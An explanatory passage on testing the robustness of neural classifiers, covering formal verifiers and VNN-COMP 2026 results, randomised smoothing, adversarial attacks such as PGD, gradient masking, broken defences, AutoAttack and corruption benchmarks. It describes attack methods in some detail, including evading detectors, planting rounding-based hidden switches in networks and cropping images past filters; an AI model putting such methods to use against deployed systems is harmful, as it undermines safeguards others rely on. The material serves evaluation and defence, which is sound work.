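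Yet the true minimum score over the larger set is 0.2. The bound is too low because the method subtracts the largest $h_2$ from the smallest $h_1$. The smallest $h_1$ requires $x_1$ = 0.4 and the largest $h_2$ requires $x_1$ = 0.8, so the two can't occur together. Interval bounds ignore that both hidden units depend on the same input.

### Branch and bound

The verifier can settle the larger set by splitting it according to the sign of $x_1 - x_2$:

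- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU leaves the difference unchanged. The score is $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.2.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, the second ReLU gives zero. The score is simply $h_1$, which is at least 0.5.

The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. This split needs a little algebra to cancel $x_1$. A verifier can instead split the inputs and use only plain intervals. If it cuts the range of $x_1$ into four strips of width 0.1, the lower bound on the score is 0.1 in every strip.

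*Branch and bound* repeats this process. The verifier bounds the score over the whole set, splits the set if the bound is inconclusive, and bounds each part separately. It drops each part it proves and stops when none remain, when it finds a counterexample or when time runs out. The number of parts can become very large, because thirty ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign allow over a billion combinations of signs. Szász and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

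Tighter bounds reduce the need for splits. Many current verifiers enclose each undecided ReLU between straight lines, so that they can keep track of the inputs. In the example, $x_1 - x_2$ runs from −0.1 to 0.7, and over that range $h_2$ never rises above the line $0.875(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1)$. Therefore

$$s \ge (x_1 + x_2) - 0.875(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) = 0.125x_1 + 1.875x_2 - 0.0875 \ge 0.15.$$

The straight line proves a positive score without any split, and its bound of 0.15 is close to the true minimum.

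### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing network without analysing the inside of that network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) presents a version in which the new classifier adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the input many times, uses the network to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

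Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the network gives the top label with probability at least $p_A$ and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change within a 2-norm distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With noise of 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

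The formula works because moving the input by a distance $r$ moves all its noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the top label's probability from 0.9 to $\Phi(1.28 - r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that probability falls to one half at $r = 0.64$, where another label can be equally likely. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could cover that distance by shifting every value by about three levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

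The developer has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies get the top label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that the true probability is at least about 0.90, which gives the radius above. If all 1,000 agree, the radius rises to only about 1.23, because the developer still can't rule out a few failures per thousand. If 100,000 copies all agreed, it would be about 1.9.

At that confidence level, each certificate has up to a one in 1,000 chance of giving a radius that is too large, so as many as ten of 10,000 test images could have this error. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies it but ships the original network to save computing time has no guarantee for its product.

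### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using cloud hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 edition. Its main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

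Thirteen tools attempted 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. The time limit was 20 seconds per problem for one set of problems about sentences and averaged 20 minutes for the largest network.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 46%.

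The 94% counts counterexamples as well as proofs, so it isn't the share of inputs on which the networks are robust. It also depends heavily on which problems people submit. Nearly a third came from the set about sentences, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. Parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. α,β-CROWN solved just 62% of the problems on two vision transformers, a more complicated type of image network, although neither has more than 76,000 parameters. It solved all 18 problems on the 138-million-parameter network, but some of those allow only a single pixel to change.

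Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer the organisers marked wrong. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts combine wrong results with missing counterexamples, so they don't show how often a verifier reports a false proof.

### Certified accuracy and the room above it

For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used six image classifiers trained to be both robust and easy to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The permitted change is the most that any pixel value may change, measured in brightness levels out of 255.

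| Test images | Permitted change | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Accuracy after the search for counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
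| TinyImageNet | 1 level | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

The last column adds the images on which the verifier ran out of time to those it certified. If the verifier reached a verdict on all the others, this column shows the share of images that the model classified correctly and for which the verifier found no counterexample under the same threat model. A separate attack program might miss some of the counterexamples the verifier found and so report a higher accuracy.

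Of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2 levels, the wide one has lower certified accuracy, but it could be more robust, because the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images. More computing time might reverse the ranking.

At 8 levels, the bounds are less than two points apart, so little uncertainty remains. But these networks misclassify more than 40% of unchanged images.

### When verifiers are wrong

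The competition's scoring can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the organisers know the answer in advance. Zhou and colleagues therefore built problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to make particular mistakes by a narrow margin and to resist attacks elsewhere. They then discarded every planted mistake that strong attacks could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples.

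Three of the four verifiers tested reported proofs for some of these problems. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false statements in one of their settings. Both tools used the same software library, which wrongly assumed that the windows in a layer that averages neighbouring values always sit side by side, with no gaps or overlap. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence when they share code. The library's developers have since fixed the fault.

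The third verifier, Marabou, had already reported proofs for every vision-transformer problem in the 2023 competition, but they turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the competition's vision-transformer set, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right, but the set can't confirm it, because the set's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples and no other tool found a counterexample in those that remained. ACT also had ten answers marked wrong elsewhere in the competition.

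Rounding causes a different kind of error, because verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ignoring rounding can invalidate the results of both complete and incomplete verifiers. Even the order of additions can change a result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done before adding the 1.

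Szász and colleagues used sums like this as hidden switches in a network that reads handwritten digits. One altered network was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% accurate when it handled them one at a time. They tried ten verifier set-ups on several such networks, and each missed at least two of the switches.

Those switches had to be planted, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both cases, studying a verifier that calculates a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can shrink as the input changes. If the correct class leads by 2 points and the lead can shrink by at most 5 points per unit of distance, a change of 0.3 can remove at most 1.5 points, so the answer cannot change. This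 check takes milliseconds per image.

On three normally trained networks, Murray found no certified test image that rounding made unsafe at the usual radius. He found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. He then tampered with the weights to add a million or more to the values leaving the last hidden layer and cancel it at the output. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers just below a million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding erases small differences between the original values. The altered digit classifier kept 98.33% accuracy, but he refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. He refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for the other two altered networks, and his search may have missed more.

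Rounding is therefore a serious concern mainly when an assessor receives the network from someone with a reason to cheat. For a developer who trained the network, ordinary software bugs are a bigger concern. Murray's method adds a separate allowance for rounding, and it rejected every certificate that he had refuted. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for the competition is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

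### Fog, cameras and hospitals

Even a flawless proof covers only its perturbation set, and fog quickly takes an image outside the sets in the table above. In a simplified model, fog blends every pixel with a light grey of 200 brightness levels:

$$\text{new value} = (1 - t) \times \text{old value} + t \times 200.$$

Blending a fraction $t$ of fog with pixel value 200 into an image raises a black pixel by $200t$ levels. A proof for changes of up to 8 levels therefore covers fog only up to $t = 0.04$, a 4% blend that a driver would hardly notice.

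A new place can change the images even more. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks, trained on German signs, was 96.45% accurate on German test images, 88.17% on Belgian ones and 81.50% on Chinese ones, even though the researchers kept only sign types that also occur in the German data. Proofs about the German test images cover only slightly altered versions of those images, so they would not have covered the Belgian or Chinese ones. Similarly, proofs about one hospital's X-rays would not cover an X-ray of a different patient taken on another hospital's scanner.

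Defenders of verification can reply that assessors don't have to use small distances. An assessor can add the fog formula in front of the classifier as an extra layer, with $t$ as the only input. A verifier can then try to prove that the answer stays correct for every $t$ from 0 to 0.5, which includes fog far outside the 8-level set. Real fog thickens with distance, so someone still has to check the formula against photographs.

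Several competition problems already use sets of this kind. One describes how an image changes when an indoor robot's camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs. However, the movements were tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The designers also simplified the set by letting each pixel vary independently between its darkest and brightest values during the movement. A proof remains valid under this simplification, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces.

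When no formula describes an input change, a second network can learn to produce it from data. The Marabou team used such a network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, then tested whether verification tools could prove that a classifier reads all of them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. A hospital could in principle train a similar network to imitate different scanners, but the proof would cover only the images the network generates, and a new scanner may produce others.

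The sentence problems have the same limitation. Their designers reworded questions such as whether a chatbot is human, converted each version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and a point inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662.

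Defenders of these proofs have their strongest case in systems with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, using five numbers that describe the situation in the air. Researchers can state properties over whole ranges of those numbers, without starting from test examples, and three tools settled all 186 problems. Another set of problems, on control systems with two to six inputs, requires proofs over the entire bounded range of states. In such systems, the perturbation set can match the inputs met in use, provided that the sensors report the numbers correctly.

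An X-ray has far too many pixels for that approach. A new hospital could run a fast check like Murray's on each image as it arrives, so that the proof at least applies to its own patients. The check would prove that small changes cannot alter the model's answer, but not that the answer is right.

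## Searching for the worst case with adversarial attacks

When a network is too large for a verifier, an assessor can still search for counterexamples with an *adversarial attack*. Each counterexample the attack finds is called an adversarial example, and it lowers the upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) set out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a small colour photograph "cat", and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attack then works as follows:

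1. Start from the photograph, or from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's probability for "cat" falls. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability.
3. Compute the *gradient*, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.
4. Move every value by a small step, say 2 levels, in whichever direction raises the loss.
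5. Push any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. This is the projection.
6. Repeat until the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

A pixel value of 120 might rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. In symbols, with loss $L$, step size $\alpha$ and perturbation set $B$, each round computes

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

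Such small changes can matter because there are so many. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose changing any one value by one level can shift the score for "cat" by 0.001 points. If every value moves 8 levels in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by about 25 points. If each moves 8 levels in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by less than half a point. A test with random noise can therefore miss a weakness that PGD finds in a few steps.

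### What the attacker can use

PGD needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, which makes it a *white-box* attack. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Square Attack, for example, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. Other black-box attacks use only the final label. Tramèr and colleagues note that even these label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if they run long enough.

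In a *transfer attack*, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. This takes little compute but is often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside after training. Tramèr and colleagues report that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such an attack leaves the target more than 50% accurate, so it cannot refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy, even if the target's true robust accuracy is zero.

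An attack that succeeds on an image proves that the model is not robust there, but any attack that fails may simply have been too weak.

Testers can reduce this doubt by running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail. Suppose two attacks each break 300 of 1,000 images, with 100 images in common. Robust accuracy appears to be 70% under each attack alone, and averaging the two results still gives 70%. But together the attacks break 500 images, so robust accuracy is at most 50%.

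### Gradient masking and how to spot it

A gradient-based attack fails if the gradient gives no useful direction. This problem, called *gradient masking*, can make a fragile model look robust.

Multiplying a model's scores by a large constant can reduce the gradient to zero. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 points, the wrong class has a probability of about 12%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but it increases the lead to 200 points and lowers the wrong class's probability to around $10^{-87}$. That is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes zero as well, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

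In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a case where a single attack made a model look far more robust than it was. An image classifier was 81.30% accurate on unchanged images and 79.67% accurate under a cross-entropy attack. With other attacks added, its accuracy fell to 40.22%. The model's developers had already reported 43.17%, so they had not been misled, but a tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have overestimated the model's robustness.

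Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs:

- A single large step finds more errors than many small ones. Repeated steps should do better unless the search is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit. An attacker with that freedom could replace the cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero.
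- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation set does not produce more errors.

These checks need little more than extra runs of existing attacks, but Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not reveal every case.

### A history of broken defences

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, but other researchers have repeatedly shown that these were less robust than reported. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, staying within the threat model that each defence's developers had chosen.

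One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's output, but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. For defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. The developers of one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as "computationally impossible".

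Both defences that held up used *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. The better-known version, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack, close to what its developers had claimed.

Developers responded by testing more carefully. By 2020, they were testing nearly all new defences with an *adaptive attack*, one designed for that defence. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and found better attacks on every one. The table gives some results from both studies.

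| Defence | Idea | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Replace pixel values with stepped codes | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Alter the image at random first | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Use an image generator to clean the image first | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
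| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Train one detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

k-Winners-Take-All was meant to spoil the gradient. A tiny change to the image alters which values are largest, so the loss jumps about and the slope at one point says little about the slope nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps.

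Other evaluations failed for more ordinary reasons. In one, the PGD code omitted the step that keeps only the sign of the gradient, which made the attack far too weak. The detectors in the last row of the table had been evaluated carefully, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected them to withstand attack. But the developers' attack raised the score of the strongest wrong detector without ensuring that it exceeded the score of the right one.

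Tramèr and colleagues' success against all thirteen defences is strong evidence that the original evaluations were too weak. Almost every team had tried to break its own defence, but Tramèr and colleagues did much better with techniques that were already well known. The result does not show that every defence of the time was worthless, because they chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and their attacks did not reduce every model's accuracy to zero.

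### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed *AutoAttack* so that its results would not depend on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with large steps and check the loss at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the point with the highest loss so far.

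One of these versions uses the cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that multiplying the scores cannot affect. In its basic form, with $z_y$ as the correct class's score and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ as the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$L = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5. The remaining two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient and so can succeed when gradient masking causes the others to fail.

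Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of the models and 30 points for eight. One image classifier's robust accuracy dropped from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, below the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' older adversarially trained model.

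*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who describe it in *RobustBench*, run the test themselves instead of relying on the developers' results. They use the same limits for every model, such as 8 levels for CIFAR-10. They exclude three kinds of model:

- models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, because gradient attacks can't work on them
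- models that behave randomly, because their answers can vary between runs and the randomness makes attacks much less effective
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive.

These rules exclude the designs whose robustness AutoAttack is most likely to overestimate. They may also exclude a good defence, a possible bias that Croce and colleagues acknowledge. For accepted models, AutoAttack flags results that look unreliable, and the leaderboard lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure.

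In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 model had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% accuracy on unchanged images. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists ten models from the leaderboard, the best of which reaches 71.07% robust accuracy. The record has risen by at least 4.5 points in five years, and probably more, since ten models are only a small part of the leaderboard. An attacker can still make the best of the ten misclassify more than a quarter of the test images with changes of at most 8 levels.

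### A fixed test or a tailored one

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and must be tuned to each defence. If they are right, a fixed suite such as AutoAttack will overestimate the robustness of any defence that happens to resist its four attacks, and developers can increase the error by designing models to do well against the suite.

k-Winners-Take-All allows a rough comparison. AutoAttack reduced an adversarially trained version to 18.50%, while Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reached 0.16%. The two teams may have tested different trained copies, since the claimed accuracies differ slightly, so the whole gap may not come from the attacks. But AutoAttack did expose most of the false claim without any tuning. Square Attack did nearly all of that work, cutting accuracy to 20.44%, while FAB found no errors at all.

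Results from tailored attacks are hard to compare because they depend on who carries out the attack. If one defence keeps 40% accuracy after an expert spends a month on it and another keeps 50% after a student spends an afternoon, nobody can tell which is more robust. A fixed suite makes scores comparable by running the same attacks with the same settings on every model.

Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. A fixed suite is better for ranking models of a familiar type. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries of 2021, additional attacks lowered the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.06 points. That agreement is encouraging, but the models' own developers ran the additional attacks and had no reason to search very hard. A claim that a new kind of defence works needs to be tested with an attack tailored to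 that defence, preferably by someone motivated to break it.

### Automating the search

Several projects try to combine the consistency of a fixed suite with some of the power of a tailored attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination with a program that chooses and combines attacks. This may produce a stronger suite, but the program can only use the components people give it, whereas Tramèr and colleagues often succeeded by writing a new loss for the specific defence they were attacking.

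AI agents that write code might also be able to break defences. AutoAdvExBench, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2025, tests this on published defences. According to Talluri's summary, one agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of tasks with real research code, while another succeeded on 54% and 21%. Because the ranking reversed on real code, the exercises are a poor guide to which agent an assessor should use. Newer agents may well do better than those of 2025, but when an agent fails to break a defence, as with any other attack, a different attack might still succeed.

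Talluri's tool, Auto-ART, is designed to save time by screening models before running the slow attacks. It measures how far apart the classes lie in the network's second-to-last layer, relative to the spread within each class. On ten CIFAR-10 models, this score ranked 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as robust accuracy did. However, Talluri tuned the thresholds on the same leaderboard and has not yet tested the method on larger images or other kinds of model.

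The tool's check for gradient masking is less convincing. Talluri reports that it detected 92% of twelve known cases, but one of its three signals is an average gradient *above* 0.1. That signal would miss the example given earlier, since multiplying a model's scores by 100 can drive the gradient to zero. The check also flagged a fast-trained model by Wong and colleagues that shows no obvious masking. In Croce and Hein's tests, a gradient attack reduced that model's accuracy to 43.22%, while the black-box attack reduced it only to 53.32%, as one would expect if the model's gradients were useful.

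Auto-ART's most useful result is that the ten models' accuracy fell by a further 23.5 points on average when Talluri took the worst result across several types of attack. The models' defences were designed for changes measured by the infinity-norm, which limits the largest change to any pixel value. The size of the fall depends on how large a change he allowed for each type of attack, but the result suggests that a leaderboard score at 8 levels is a poor guide to robustness against other types of change.

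### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that attacks of this kind do not resemble what real attackers do, and Apruzzese and colleagues later repeated the objection in the title of their paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". For example, someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it, mirror it, add a border or photograph it on a screen. They have no reason to keep every pixel within 8 levels of the original, and they probably never see the filter's weights.

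Another criticism is that the standard attacks are too easy to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8 levels alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch almost all of them, which would stop most such attacks in practice. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, so these high detection rates don't show that a determined attacker would be caught. Tramèr and colleagues studied a different detector, which its developers said caught 71.4% of attacks at the same 8 levels. The detector caught none once they designed an attack to evade it.

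Croce and colleagues defend small-norm robustness as "necessary but not sufficient". If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, a model that changes its answer has made a mistake, whether or not anyone would exploit it. Small-norm attacks can also find mistakes that ordinary tests miss. One model in Croce and Hein's study was 89.16% accurate on unchanged images, but only 0.28% accurate when the attack could change them by up to 8 levels.

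That is a good reason to run the test, but calling it "necessary" for every use is too strong. The filter's operator may care much more about crops than about faint pixel patterns, and a model that resists the patterns may still miss banned pictures that have been cropped. Robust accuracy at 8 levels also doesn't measure how many banned pictures will get through, because that depends on what people try.

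The operator can keep the worst-case search but change the perturbation set. Combining 20 crops, 10 borders and optional mirroring gives 400 versions of each banned picture. A program can try them all without computing a gradient, and the filter passes the test for that picture only if it blocks every version.

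## Controlled tests with noise, blur and other chosen changes

In a controlled test, the tester chooses a change beforehand, such as blur or fog, applies it to every test input and measures the model's average loss in performance. An attack program, by contrast, searches for whichever permitted change does the most damage. As in a laboratory experiment, the tester varies only one thing, so if a model is 92% accurate on sharp photographs and 80% accurate on blurred copies of them, the blur caused the twelve-point loss.

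### ImageNet-C

Most such tests of image models follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and altered them with fifteen kinds of *corruption*, meaning damage that no attacker has designed:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
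- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the image set. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) describes the design as a causal diagram in which the clean photograph, the type of corruption and its severity determine the test image. A tester who raises only the severity can attribute any extra errors to it.

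Researchers can easily change a second factor by accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noisy image also has slight compression damage. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, applies rain, snow, fog and darkness to one collection of videos and eight other corruptions, such as blur, to different collections. Comparing each video with its clean version is still valid, but if a model loses more accuracy in fog than with blur, the difference may come from the videos rather than the corruptions.

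### How an average can hide a failure

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of this figure over the fifteen corruptions, and lower is better. The example below uses invented error rates for two corruptions.

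| | Noise, severity 1 to 5 (%) | Sum | Fog, severity 1 to 5 (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 150 | 30, 40, 55, 80, 95 | 300 |
| Model B | 36, 40, 45, 50, 54 | 225 | 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 | 225 |
| Baseline | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 300 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 300 |

Models A and B both have a mean corruption error (mCE) of 75%. Model A's corruption error is 50% (150/300) for noise and 100% (300/300) for fog, while Model B's is 75% for both. But Model A misclassifies 95% of the images in the thickest fog, and Model B never misclassifies more than 55%.

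Now suppose the tester had picked a baseline that makes fewer errors with noise and more with fog, with sums of 200 and 400. Model A's mCE stays at 75%, but Model B's rises to 84%, because its corruption errors are now 112.5% for noise and 56.25% for fog. Model A appears more robust, though neither model has changed. The more errors the baseline makes in fog, the lower every other model's corruption error for fog.

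In the published results, VGG-19 has an mCE of 88.9%, better than AlexNet's 100%, but it makes slightly more errors than AlexNet on pixelated images (102% of AlexNet's error).

The mCE also mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7%, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compute a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images before comparing them. ResNet-50 scores 105% on that measure, so corruption raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. An assessor deciding whether a model can work in fog needs its fog error rates at each severity, which neither average includes.

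### Tests that need no correct answer

Testing a model on ImageNet-C requires a correct label for every photograph. Software engineers have long had to test programs whose correct output nobody knows, and they use *metamorphic testing* to do it. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, a program that computes sines must give the same answer for 1.3 and π − 1.3, so the tester can check it without knowing the sine of 1.3.

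CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, applies the idea to language software. It can be used, for example, to test a model that classifies airline reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes "The flight to Madrid was good" to "The flight to Lisbon was good", and the prediction should stay the same. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester changes the original sentence to "The flight to Madrid was not good", and the prediction should become less favourable. The two tests work best together, because a model that labels every review favourable would pass the first but fail the second.

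The tester still has to be right about how a change to the input should affect the output. In "cheap by London standards", replacing London with a less expensive city implies that the meal cost less, so a different output could be reasonable.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a test for images that needs no labels. ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 gradually changing frames, for instance by sliding the picture one pixel at a time, and measures how often the model's answer changes between frames. When the scale of the picture changed gradually, ResNet-18, a small network, changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps. At least some of those answers must be wrong, since the object stays the same throughout.

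### Tables of records

Slightly altering a row in a table, unlike slightly blurring a photograph, may produce an example that cannot exist. If a tester changes "season" from winter to summer but leaves the temperature at −10 °C, the tester learns little about how the model behaves on real records.

In *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues perturb each column separately. They add Gaussian noise to numeric values, scaled to the column's standard deviation. They redraw categorical values with a probability of about 18% at the noise level they use, choosing each new value according to how common it is in the data. They then measure agreement between the model's original and new predictions using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The procedure is simple and needs no labels, but it can produce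 unrealistic combinations, such as a summer record with a winter temperature.

Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, try to keep the records plausible. They work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, and their method has several safeguards:

- The noise follows the correlations in the data. If unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises, the noise tends to move them in opposite directions.
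- In an adaptive version, the noise is smaller where records lie close together and larger where they are sparse.
- Values that leave the observed range return to its edge, and whole-number columns get whole numbers.
- Categories change only to combinations that occur in the training data, and the tester leaves them alone if they are closely tied to other columns.

The results of a noise test can be summarised by comparing each new prediction with the original one. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for a borrower, and 11%, 8% and 12% for three noisy copies of the borrower's record. The changes are 1, −2 and 2 percentage points, and their root mean square is the square root of (1 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 1.7 points. Averaging this over all borrowers gives a score for comparing models.

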